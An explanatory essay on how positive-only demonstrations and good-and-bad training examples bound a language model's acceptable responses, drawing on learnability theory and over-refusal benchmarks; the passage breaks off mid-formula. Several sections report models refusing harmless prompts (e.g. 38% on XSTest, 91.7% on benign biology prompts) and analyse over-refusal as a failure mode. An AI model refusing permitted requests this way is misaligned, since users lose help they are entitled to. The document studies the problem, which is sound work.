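# Training Models on Good Examples Alone or on Good and Bad Examples: How Each Bounds Acceptable Behaviour

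## What it means for training data to bound a model's behaviour

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on examples of how to respond. Some data sets contain only good responses. Others contrast good responses with bad ones, so that training also indicates what to avoid. Both are meant to keep the model's responses to new prompts within limits the developer would accept. Comparing how tightly they do this requires defining those limits in terms of the probabilities the model assigns to responses.

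### How training moves probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the prompt and the response so far. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the first token of a two-token reply has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the reply has probability 0.4. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so raising the probability of one response lowers the combined probability of the rest. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that language models commonly give every string some positive probability. Training can therefore reduce the probability of an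 unwanted response to nearly zero, but usually not to exactly zero.

Pretraining, the first stage, fits these probabilities to a large body of text and produces a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats the base model as an approximation to the distribution of its training text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who can write many characters, real and fictional. Some of those characters give sound advice and some do not, and the base model assigns probability to both. Post-training then reinforces helpful and accurate responses and makes inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

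In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how far post-training can change the frequency of a single response, a line from a film. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, produced the line in 3.52% of 10,000 samples. Fine-tuning on a mixture in which the line made up a fifth of the examples raised that to 28.75%, and fine-tuning in reverse, to suppress the line, lowered it to 0.00%. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which samples responses and reinforces the ones that earn a reward, and rewarded only the exact line. The original model went from 3.52% to 99.9%. The suppressed model stayed at 0.00%, because it never produced the line and so never earned a reward. Later training can easily bring back a response that a model gives 3% of the time, even though a casual user would see little difference between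 3% and 0%.

Most of a fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from pretraining. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared a model before and after fine-tuning on code-reasoning examples, one token position at a time. The fine-tuned model's token was also the base model's first choice at 78.9% of positions, and the base model ranked it below third at only 5.5%. The base model's probabilities therefore matter a good deal in situations the examples don't cover.

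### The acceptable set and two ways to miss it

For a given prompt, the acceptable set is all the responses the developer would allow. Kalai and colleagues use a formal version of this idea, in which they split plausible strings into a valid set and an error set and define a model's error rate as the total probability it puts on the error set. The violation rate is the same quantity measured on real output, as the share of responses that fall outside the acceptable set. Nobody writes down the full acceptable set, and training data contain only a few responses from it and perhaps a few from outside it.

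A school science question shows what is at stake: "Which substance is a compound?" Suppose that a model has only four responses to it.

- G, "table salt", is correct, and the training data demonstrate it.
- H, "carbon dioxide", is just as correct, but the training data never show it.
- N, "salt water", is a near-miss, an unacceptable response that closely resembles an acceptable one. (Salt water is a mixture.)
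- U, "is playing the piano", is unrelated text.

The question and three of the answers come from *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025), which traces the interest in near-misses to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning. The carbon dioxide answer and the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and a decent model would give the piano a probability lower than one in ten.

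| | G | H | N | U | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tight bound | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Loose bound | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Too narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A tight bound nearly eliminates irrelevant and unacceptable responses while keeping the acceptable ones. A loose bound removes irrelevant responses, which were never the main concern, but leaves most of the unacceptable ones. A narrow bound has the same violation rate as a tight one but also nearly eliminates some acceptable responses, so anyone who counts only violations will judge the two equally good.

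"Keeping H" can be defined in more than one way. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request for an example of a noble gas, which has seven correct answers. On one view, a model should give each answer the same probability. On another, it should follow how often each appears in text, which leaves very little probability for oganesson. The tight row above splits the freed probability in the old two-to-one ratio, which is only one option. At a minimum, H's probability should not fall below its initial 0.20.

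The narrow case does little harm on this one prompt, since table salt is a good answer, unless the user asks for a second example. The harm is clearer when a single safe response replaces the acceptable ones on many prompts. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that "I don't know" counts as valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, use "hallucination" for outputting invalid strings and "mode collapse" for missing part of the valid range.

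Users of deployed assistants notice narrowness as over-refusal, when the model refuses requests it should answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 dangerous ones for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. Such a refusal is strictly a violation too, because it lies outside the acceptable set for a harmless question. Researchers still count it separately from harmful or false content, because reducing one can increase the other. A small model from the French company Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts but complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Adding a protective system prompt reduced the unsafe behaviour but raised full refusals of harmless prompts to 9.6%.

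The trade-off is not visible when models from different makers are compared. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the opposite profile, at 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.70% and 11.70%). A developer adjusting a single model can still face the trade-off that appeared in the Mistral model, but one error rate can't be used to infer the other across different models.

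Both of these studies took the model's most probable token at every step instead of sampling, which limits what they could find. On the compound question, this procedure would return "table salt" every time, since the four answers differ from the first word on. It would therefore record no violations, even though the model puts 0.40 of its probability outside the acceptable set. When a near-miss is the second most probable answer, finding it requires sampling repeatedly or reading the probabilities directly.

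Newer models still over-refuse, at least in narrow fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of runs on benign biology prompts, though the figure comes from only 12 prompts with five trials each. Some blocking of benign uses is deliberate. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the classifiers guarding its Fable 5.1 model would continue to block some benign uses because the model's greater cyber capabilities called for a wider safety margin.

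### Demonstrations and two kinds of contrast

A demonstration is a prompt paired with one acceptable response for the model to imitate, and data that consist only of demonstrations are positive-only. Developers usually train on such data with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each demonstrated response. No response in the data is marked as bad, so if salt water becomes less probable, that is a side effect of table salt becoming more probable.

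Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens or whole responses that somebody has marked as bad. Hamdan and Yuret mention its use against repetitive and dull text. Preference pairs supply both good and bad examples, since each pair contains two responses to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by widening the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected response, measured against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses first and DPO afterwards. In practice, then, developers often decide whether to add contrasting examples to demonstrations, and seldom consider replacing the demonstrations.

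The guide's data illustrate response contrast, which pairs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. In one example, a customer asks how to review a product. The preferred reply politely directs the customer to the account dashboard, and the rejected one begins "Yo, just leave some quick stars or whatever". A model can learn from this pair how to answer that customer, but not which customers to turn away.

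Prompt contrast, a pair of similar prompts that call for different treatment, supplies that second kind of information. For example, one prompt might ask how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and the other how to kill a person. Röttger and colleagues made their unsafe prompts by changing as few words of each safe prompt as they could, because a model that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both prompts alike.

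Prompt contrast does not require a bad response. A developer can demonstrate a helpful answer to the prompt about the process and a refusal of the prompt about the person, and the data still contain only good examples. This complicates any comparison between demonstrations and preference pairs. If the pairs also cover more borderline prompts, an improvement may be due to the prompts rather than the rejected responses.

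The source of the bad responses also matters. In OpenAI's guide, the rejected replies come from a model instructed to be terse and to show no empathy or politeness. A model that is already courteous would give such replies very little probability, so making them even less likely corrects few of the mistakes it actually makes. An on-policy response is one sampled from the model being trained. Ten such samples on the compound question would include about three that answer salt water, the error this model is prone to, and about two that answer carbon dioxide, which a competent grader would pass even though nobody had written it as a demonstration. Reinforcement fine-tuning, which the guide also describes, uses on-policy samples. The model generates outputs, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the better ones. This method can't reinforce a response the model never samples, as the suppressed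 film line showed.

### Recognising an acceptable response and producing one

The discussion so far has concerned the responses a model generates, but many experiments test something easier, which is whether the model can pick out the acceptable response from those it is offered. Hamdan and Yuret tested their method this way because it combines two separately trained copies of a model and cannot easily generate text. They used only multiple-choice questions and scored each offered answer by its likelihood. The untrained model in the table would pass such a test because it gives "table salt" a probability of 0.40 and "salt water" only 0.30, yet it would still answer "salt water" three times in ten when generating its own responses.

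Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect generating valid strings to be harder than judging whether a string is valid. They use a language model as a classifier by counting any string above a certain probability as valid, and test it on an equal mix of valid strings and random errors. When possible errors far outnumber valid strings and the model is well calibrated, its error rate in generation is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. Intuitively, this is because generating a string implicitly requires judging every candidate the model might have produced.

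A perfect generator and a perfect judge could also score the same answers differently. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a good judge should accept both with near certainty, while a generator may reasonably prefer the common phrase. Low probability is therefore weak evidence that a model treats a response as wrong. High probability is also weak evidence that it treats a response as right. When a prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, the model they examined gave a higher generation score to a short email with only a few placeholders than to one that followed the instruction, although it ranked the two correctly as a judge.

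Greater capability may not close the gap between validating answers and producing them. *UQ* (2025) tested a range of models on hard unsolved questions and found that, in more capable models, the ability to validate candidate answers grew faster than the ability to produce them, though the trend was noisy in part of the data.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 pairs of prompts. Each pair keeps a user's stored preference and request the same but changes the circumstances, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one case. When eight leading models picked replies from a list of four, they chose fitting ones in both cases for 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own replies, both were fitting for only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. The two ranges follow different scoring rules, and Lu and colleagues warn against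 comparing them directly. A narrower comparison, limited to pairs on which a model had chosen correctly both times, avoids much of this problem. On those pairs, a single AI judge found that the model's written answers still applied the preference in both cases 71.8% to 92.2% of the time. In one example, the user drank only hand-poured coffee but had credit only for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the reply recommending the urn's coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

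## What positive examples can and cannot determine in principle

Demonstrations show some of the acceptable responses. A response missing from them may be unacceptable, or it may be good but never have come up. Learning theorists have studied an idealized version of this problem since 1967. They allow the learner endless examples and unlimited computing power, so anything it still cannot work out cannot be learned from that kind of data.

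### Naming the set

E. Mark Gold posed the problem as a game, partly to model how children learn a language. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that followed. In the game, the learner is given a list of candidate sets. An adversary secretly picks one as the target and reveals its members one by one, in any order, provided every member eventually appears. After each example the learner guesses a candidate, and nobody tells it whether it was right. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it guesses the target every time, though it need not know when it has reached that point. A collection of candidates is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every target in the collection and every order of presentation.

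If the learner's guess lacks some member of the target, that member eventually appears and refutes the guess. But if the guess contains the whole target and more, every example the adversary can show also belongs to the guess, so no example ever refutes it. A learner that works down the list, dropping each candidate when an example contradicts it, therefore gets stuck at the first candidate that is too large.

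For some collections of candidates, no strategy works, not even always naming the smallest candidate that fits. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows this with arithmetic progressions, but a simpler collection conveys the idea. It has one candidate for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, containing all the integers from −n upward, and one further candidate containing all the integers.

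The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 upward". It then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "−1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary keeps going upward, and the set the learner failed to guess is the target. If the learner makes them all, the adversary shows every integer, so the target is the set of all integers, and the learner has guessed something else infinitely often. More computing power would not help, because the argument applies to any rule that turns examples into guesses.

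### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections are identifiable. Each candidate L must have a tell-tale, a finite set T of members of L such that no candidate in the collection both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared, a learner can name L without risking that the target is a smaller set inside it. If L is wrong, the target must have a member outside L, and that member will eventually appear. A computer program also needs some way of listing the tell-tales.

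The set of all integers has no tell-tale in the collection above. Any finite set of integers has a smallest member, and the candidate that starts there (or at 0, if the smallest member is positive) contains the whole finite set but leaves out some integers.

Among the positive whole numbers, the collection consisting of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on meets Angluin's condition, even though the multiples of 1 include every number and so no example ever rules them out. A single number is enough for each tell-tale, and for the multiples of i we can use T = {i}. If the multiples of j include i, then j divides i and therefore divides every multiple of i. The multiples of j then include all the multiples of i, so they can't be a proper subset of them.

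A learner can identify this collection by always guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far. Suppose the target is the multiples of 6 and the first examples are 24 and 36. Their greatest common divisor is 12, so the learner guesses the multiples of 12, which leaves out part of the target. When 30 appears, the divisor drops to 6. It cannot drop further, because 6 divides every example and therefore their greatest common divisor. For the same reason, the guess never includes numbers outside the target. The guess is correct by the time 6 itself appears, if not sooner. But no limit can be set in advance on the number of examples needed, because the adversary can show any number of multiples of 12 first.

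This no longer holds if we add, for each even number, a candidate that contains all the other even numbers, such as "the even numbers except 10". The full set of even numbers then has no tell-tale, because for any finite set T of even numbers, we can pick an even number outside T, and the candidate that lacks only that number contains T and is smaller than the full set. A learner that has seen a million even numbers but not 10 cannot tell whether 10 is excluded or has just not appeared yet. The compound question has the same problem, since neither carbon dioxide nor salt water appears in the demonstrations and only one of them is wrong. A collection whose candidates can have arbitrary exceptions will usually fail Angluin's condition, and real standards for acceptable responses have many exceptions.

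### Producing new members without naming the set

An assistant may not need to know the whole acceptable set to respond acceptably. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the goal of the game accordingly. After each example, the learner outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and it generates in the limit if all its outputs from some point on belong to the target. They proved that one algorithm can do this for any list of infinite sets, including lists for which no learner can always identify the target. In the integer game this is easy, because once the adversary has shown 5, the learner can output 6, 7, 8 and so on without learning where the target begins.

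That trick works because 6 belongs to every candidate that contains 5. Sometimes no unseen string belongs to every candidate that still fits. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, each candidate is an arithmetic progression plus an arbitrary finite set of extra numbers, so the examples so far might all be extras. Their general algorithm handles such cases as well. At step t it does the following:

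1. Take the first t candidates on the list and discard any that lack an example already shown.
2. Mark a remaining candidate as critical if it is a subset of every remaining candidate that comes before it on the list.
3. Choose the critical candidate furthest down the list and output a member of it that the adversary has not shown.

Each critical candidate is a subset of those before it. The target is on the list, with finitely many candidates ahead of it. Any of these that does not contain the whole target is missing some member of the target, so the algorithm discards it when that member appears. Once all such candidates are gone, every remaining candidate ahead of the target contains it, so the target is critical. The candidate chosen in step 3 is then either the target or a later critical candidate, which is a subset of the target. All its members are therefore valid, even though the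 algorithm never learns which critical candidate is the target.

In the collection of multiples, for example, suppose the target is the multiples of 4 and the adversary shows 8, 16, 24 and so on up to 64, then 4. The algorithm outputs the smallest unseen member of the set it has chosen.

| Step | Newest example | Chosen candidate | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Multiples of 1 | 1 | No |
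| 2 | 16 | Multiples of 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 24 | Multiples of 2 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 32 | Multiples of 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 8 | 64 | Multiples of 8 | 72 | Yes |
| 9 | 4 | Multiples of 4 | 12 | Yes |

The early errors come from choosing too large a set. By step 8 the set is too small, and it omits half of the valid numbers until 4 appears.

The algorithm in the table compares infinite sets directly. A more practical version only tests whether particular strings belong to particular candidates, and checks containment over a finite stretch that grows as the game goes on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend the result to prompts, where the learner completes a given opening into a valid string. This works even for openings that have not appeared in any example, as long as every candidate has arbitrarily long strings that begin that way.

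The guarantee sets no limit on how long the errors last. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) considers a collection of candidates that each contain every string except for a finite set. The algorithm above eventually succeeds on this collection. But for any learner and any number of rounds T, if the adversary avoids showing strings that the learner has already output, some candidate contains all the examples shown and excludes all the learner's outputs. If that candidate is the target, the learner has made T errors in T rounds. When the list of candidates is finite, Kleinberg and Mullainathan do give a number of examples, fixed in advance, after which every output is valid.

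### What is lost in breadth

A learner that generates without errors may still leave out much of the target, as the algorithm does at step 8. Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a generator could eventually achieve both validity and breadth, so that the strings it can output are exactly the unseen members of the target. They proved that no generator can do this if the collection is not identifiable. If one did, its possible outputs and the examples already shown would together make up the target. One could then identify the target by comparing this combined set with each candidate on the list, checking more strings at every step, and naming the first candidate that matches so far. This contradicts the assumption that the collection is not identifiable.

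This proof requires that we can compute whether a given string is in the generator's range, as we can for any system that builds text one token at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues prove the same impossibility without a hostile adversary, when the examples are random draws from a distribution that covers the target. They also show that the task remains impossible for a generator whose range eventually stops changing, even if it may omit finitely many members of the target.

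Much less is lost if partial coverage is enough. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm may cover only a vanishing share of the target, while a later one by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of it for any countable list of candidate languages. Coverage here is measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may use up the other half as examples, which the generator may not repeat. So a generator with positive examples alone can in principle reach a violation rate of zero and still cover a substantial part of the acceptable set.

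Applying these results to a language model requires some interpretation because, in the proofs, a string is part of the generator's range if its probability is above zero. A model that gives every string some tiny probability would have complete breadth and also count as making errors forever. The results are informative only if we ignore strings below some probability threshold.

### What labelled errors add

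Gold also studied a stream that contains every possible string, each labelled as belonging to the target or not. With these labels, every countable collection is identifiable. The learner names the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. A candidate that is too large contains some string outside the target, and the learner rejects it once that string appears with its label. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to show that a generator given such labels can achieve validity and full breadth on any countable list.

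Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the same contrast to checking a model's outputs. Their detector receives a stream of strings from the target and can check whether the model would output any given string. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a string outside the target. They prove that a detector given only positive examples can do this if and only if the collection of possible targets is identifiable.

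The easy half of the proof starts with a learner that can identify the target. The detector searches for a string that the model outputs but the learner's current guess excludes. The other half starts with a detector, which the learner runs on each candidate in turn, treating the candidate as a model's set of outputs. The detector eventually flags every candidate larger than the target, and the examples rule out every candidate that lacks a member of the target. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

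Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but they mistakenly state that no detector exists for this collection. The collection has tell-tales, so by their own theorem it has a detector. When the target is the even numbers, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually reaches 2, and the detector can then flag any model that outputs an odd number. As they say, no example ever rules out the multiples of 1, but this defeats only learners that rely solely on elimination. The error does not affect their theorems.

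With full labels, detection is always possible. The detector reports no errors until the stream contains a negatively labelled string that the model would output, and it reports errors from then on. It doesn't use the positive labels. If the model is sound, the detector is right from the start, but the stream never confirms this.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited because the theorem requires every string outside the target to appear eventually with its label, whereas a preference data set labels only a few thousand or a few million of an unlimited number of bad responses. Each label classifies only one string unless the learner can generalise from it. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs in practice.

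### A separate collection of harmful examples

Developers are more likely to have separate collections of normal and harmful responses. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) models this with a set K and a harmful set H that may overlap it. The learner sees a stream of examples from both sets, each labelled with the set it comes from. Its target is the safe set, which is K with every member of H removed.

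Identification is still impossible in general. In the construction that shows this, K is all the integers. At first the adversary shows only 0 and the positive even numbers as harmful, so the safe set seems to be the negative numbers and the positive odd ones. When the learner names that set, the adversary shows −1 as harmful. When the learner names the corrected set, the adversary shows −2 as harmful, and so on. If the learner names the corrected set every time, the adversary eventually shows every negative number as harmful. The safe set is then only the positive odd numbers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

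In the construction by Anastasopoulos and colleagues, identification fails because the learner lacks reliable positives. The adversary shows −5 as a member of K early on and may show it as harmful much later, so its appearance in K never establishes that it is safe. Ordinary responses that nobody has checked for harm are unreliable positives for the same reason. Anastasopoulos and colleagues instead attribute the failure to missing negatives, since a string can lie outside the safe set without being in H, and then no label marks it as unsafe. That can block identification on its own, but it does not happen in their construction, where K contains every integer and the stream eventually shows every unsafe one as harmful.

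Safe generation requires less of the learner, which only has to output unseen members of the safe set, or a special symbol if that set is finite or empty. Even so, no method works for every pair of lists. Suppose the learner knows that K is all the integers, and that H is either the integers from −n upward, for some n, or all the integers. While the harmful examples are consistent with H being the integers from 0 upward, the learner must eventually output a negative number. The adversary then extends the harmful examples to −1 and waits for the learner to output something lower. If this continues forever, H is all the integers, and the learner should have settled on the special symbol but never did.

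Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. With a method that always generates safely, a learner could test whether one candidate lies inside a second by treating the second as harmful and checking whether anything in the first remains safe. It could then sort the candidates that fit the examples, smaller ones first, and name the first as its answer.

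The last step assumes that the examples will eventually rule out every candidate ahead of the target, which can fail when there are infinitely many smaller candidates. If the target is all the integers, new candidates of the form "all integers from −n upward" keep being placed ahead of it, and the learner never names the target. Neither this task nor identification is possible for every collection, but the comparison does not hold for each individual collection. If K and H both come from a collection containing the set of even numbers and every version of it with one number missing, the safe set never has more than one member, so the special symbol is always correct even though no learner can identify K.

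Safe generation becomes possible if K minus H is infinite for every pair of candidates from the two lists. The learner then uses a small guess for K, as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, and a large guess for H, and outputs something in the first guess but not the second. Without that assumption, the large guess for H might cover everything in the guess for K, and the learner would output the special symbol even though safe strings exist, which in an assistant would be over-refusal. Anastasopoulos and colleagues draw the practical lesson that too broad a definition of harm can make the task intractable, and that narrow definitions are easier to satisfy.

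### Pairs that do not mark the better response

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies streams of string pairs in which exactly one string of each pair belongs to the target, with no label showing which. Every member of the target appears at least once in the stream. Ordinary preference data also mark which response is better, so this setting isolates what can be learned from the contrast without that label.

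Their first example shows that a learner can fail to identify the target when it isn't told which member of each pair is positive. Let A and B be two infinite sets with no members in common, one of which is the target. A single example known to be positive would identify the target. But if the adversary pairs the first member of A with the first member of B, the second with the second, and so on, every pair is consistent with both sets, and the learner can never tell which is the target.

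In their second example, the pairs do better than positive examples because some of the data are wrong. Each candidate contains every string except one, which Li and colleagues call its hole. If a stream of positive examples may include one error, the adversary can show every string once, which fits every candidate because any of the strings could be the hole. With pairs, every correct pair must include the hole, because it is the only string outside the target. The learner counts how many pairs each string is missing from. The hole's count stops growing once the corrupted pairs are over, while every other string's count grows without limit. The learner can therefore find the hole despite any finite number of corrupted pairs, without knowing that number.

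Such cases are unusual. For clean pairs, Li and colleagues prove that a collection is identifiable if and only if it has tell-tales and satisfies one further condition. The condition is that whenever neither of two candidates contains the other, the two share at least one member and together cover every possible string. Realistic standards for responses fail this condition because some text is unacceptable under all of them. On the compound question, one candidate might accept table salt and carbon dioxide, and another might accept table salt and salt water, while both exclude "is playing the piano". The pairs "table salt, is playing the piano" and "carbon dioxide, salt water" each contain exactly one acceptable answer under either candidate, so they cannot show which standard the developer intends.

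### From endless streams to trained models

All of these results assume that the target could be any set on a long list and that the learner knows only the list and the stream of examples. Most also assume a worst-case order of examples and error-free data. Kalavasis and colleagues show that random sampling alone does not make more collections identifiable. Random sampling does let a learner treat the long absence of a response as evidence against it, which matters a great deal when the aim is a low error rate rather than certainty.

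Gold's standard is stricter than developers would usually need. A learner that settles on the even numbers when the target is the even numbers except 10 has failed, although only one of its infinitely many possible outputs is wrong. The standard does not account for how often an error would occur. That frequency is crucial for a language model, because a single near-miss can take up a large share of the probability, as salt water did before training, with 0.30. The impossibility theorems therefore put no lower limit on a model's violation rate, and the possibility theorems do not predict the rate after 10,000 demonstrations.

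The least realistic assumption is that the learner starts without treating any candidate as more likely than another. Johnson (2004) describes a similar argument about children, that if they get no negative information, some innate ability must keep them from settling on too large a language, and notes that views differ on what Gold's theorem shows. Pretraining could constrain a model in the same way by making most candidates implausible from the start. If it leaves only finitely many candidates, positive examples are always enough to identify the target in the limit.

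Even with only two candidate standards, positive examples may not determine which is right. Suppose pretraining leaves "correct answers" and "answers that sound correct" as the only plausible standards. Correct answers also sound correct, so every demonstration of a correct answer fits both, and no number of them will rule out the looser standard. A learner that always names the smaller set would get this right, but the game doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model behaves this way.

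## One-class and positive-unlabeled learning

Gold and Angluin let the examples come in any order. If the demonstrations are instead a random sample of acceptable responses, a kind of response that never appears is probably rare. For example, if one kind makes up 1% of acceptable responses, the chance that 500 random demonstrations all miss it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. One-class learning relies on this inference to draw a boundary using only positive examples. Positive-unlabeled learning also uses unlabeled examples, which may or may not be acceptable.

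### The smallest set around the examples

Suppose a developer scores each reply from a support assistant on length and reading level, and the acceptable replies are exactly those within some unknown range on each scale. On a chart of length against reading level, the acceptable set is a rectangle. A learner can draw the smallest rectangle that contains every demonstration. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so it never includes an unacceptable reply, but it may leave out acceptable replies near the edges.

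A textbook argument limits the share of acceptable replies that the learned rectangle leaves out. It uses four strips, one along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the acceptable replies. If every strip contains at least one demonstration, the learned rectangle reaches into all four and leaves out at most ε in total. The chance that n random demonstrations all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)^n, so the chance that they miss at least one strip is at most 4(1 − ε/4)^n, which is less than 4e^(−εn/4). Keeping this chance below δ takes n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ) demonstrations. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 40 × ln 80, or 176 demonstrations, which give at least a 95% chance that the learned rectangle covers at least 90% of acceptable replies. It admits no unacceptable ones. With 100 scales instead of two, there are 200 edges, and the same guarantee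 takes 16,589 demonstrations.

The approach carries over to other families of sets if every group of examples has a smallest set in the family that contains it. This holds when the overlap of any sets in the family also belongs to the family. For example, the overlap of two rectangles is a rectangle. Sets of multiples also have this property, which is why the greatest-common-divisor rule worked for them. The numbers that are multiples of both 4 and 6, for instance, are the multiples of 12.

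Regions on one side of a straight line fail this test. Many such regions contain all the demonstrations, but none lies inside all the others, so the data don't determine which way the boundary runs. Standards with arbitrary exceptions also fail, for the same reason they usually fail Angluin's condition.

A family of regions can also be too flexible, as convex regions (those without dents or holes) are. Their overlap is always convex, so there is a smallest one containing the demonstrations. But if the acceptable replies lie on a circle, that region is a polygon with the demonstrations as its corners, and it leaves out nearly all the other acceptable replies, however many demonstrations there are. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which a family can pick out every possible subset. It is 4 for rectangles aligned with a chart's axes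 and infinite for convex regions, and a sample bound like the one above requires it to be finite.

The guarantee also assumes that the family contains the true acceptable set. If long replies and technical replies are both acceptable but long technical replies are not, the acceptable set is L-shaped. The smallest rectangle around it includes the unacceptable corner, and further demonstrations cannot remove that corner.

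### One-class methods and the background they assume

The one-class support vector machine can draw far more varied shapes. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues introduced it in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001). The method turns each example x into a vector φ(x), with similar examples pointing in similar directions, and looks for a flat boundary that separates the n examples from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

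minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The vector w gives the direction of the boundary, ρ is the threshold, and ξᵢ is how far example i falls below that threshold. The trained model accepts a new response x if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ. A flat boundary in the space of vectors can correspond to a curved boundary around the original examples, or to boundaries around several separate regions of them.

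The developer sets the parameter ν, between 0 and 1, which is the largest share of the training examples that may fall outside the boundary. With 1,000 demonstrations and ν = 0.05, at most 50 fall outside. The parameter therefore limits how many good responses the machine rejects in training, but not how many bad responses it accepts, which the developer cannot measure with positive examples alone.

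Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made explicit the background distribution that one-class learning assumes. They define the target as the region where examples are common relative to this background. If q(x) is the share of x among the demonstrations and μ(x) its share in the background, the region contains every x for which q(x) > t·μ(x), where t is a threshold. They showed that finding this region is the same task as ordinary classification, with the demonstrations as positives and draws from the background as negatives. The best classifier accepts exactly this region if the positives get weight 1/(1 + t) and the negatives t/(1 + t).

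The choice of background can therefore reverse the answer. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the demonstrations for the compound question give table salt 60% of the time, carbon dioxide 30% and, by mistake, salt water 10%.

| Answer | Share of demonstrations | Even background | Ratio | Uneven background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
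| Salt water | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| "Is playing the piano" | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.0 |

The classifier accepts the two correct answers against the even background, but with the same demonstrations and threshold, it accepts salt water and rejects carbon dioxide against the uneven one. An even background over all strings of text would be a poor choice for a language model, because nearly all such strings are gibberish. A classifier could do well against it just by recognising English, and so could still accept near-misses, which are also in English.

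### Recovering the missing negatives from unlabeled data

A developer can collect a background instead of assuming one, for example by logging responses that nobody has graded. This pool contains both good and bad responses, so treating it all as bad would penalise a classifier for accepting good ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) describes how to correct for this.

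Let π be the share of the pool that is acceptable. A classifier's error rate is

π × (share of positives it rejects) + (1 − π) × (share of negatives it accepts).

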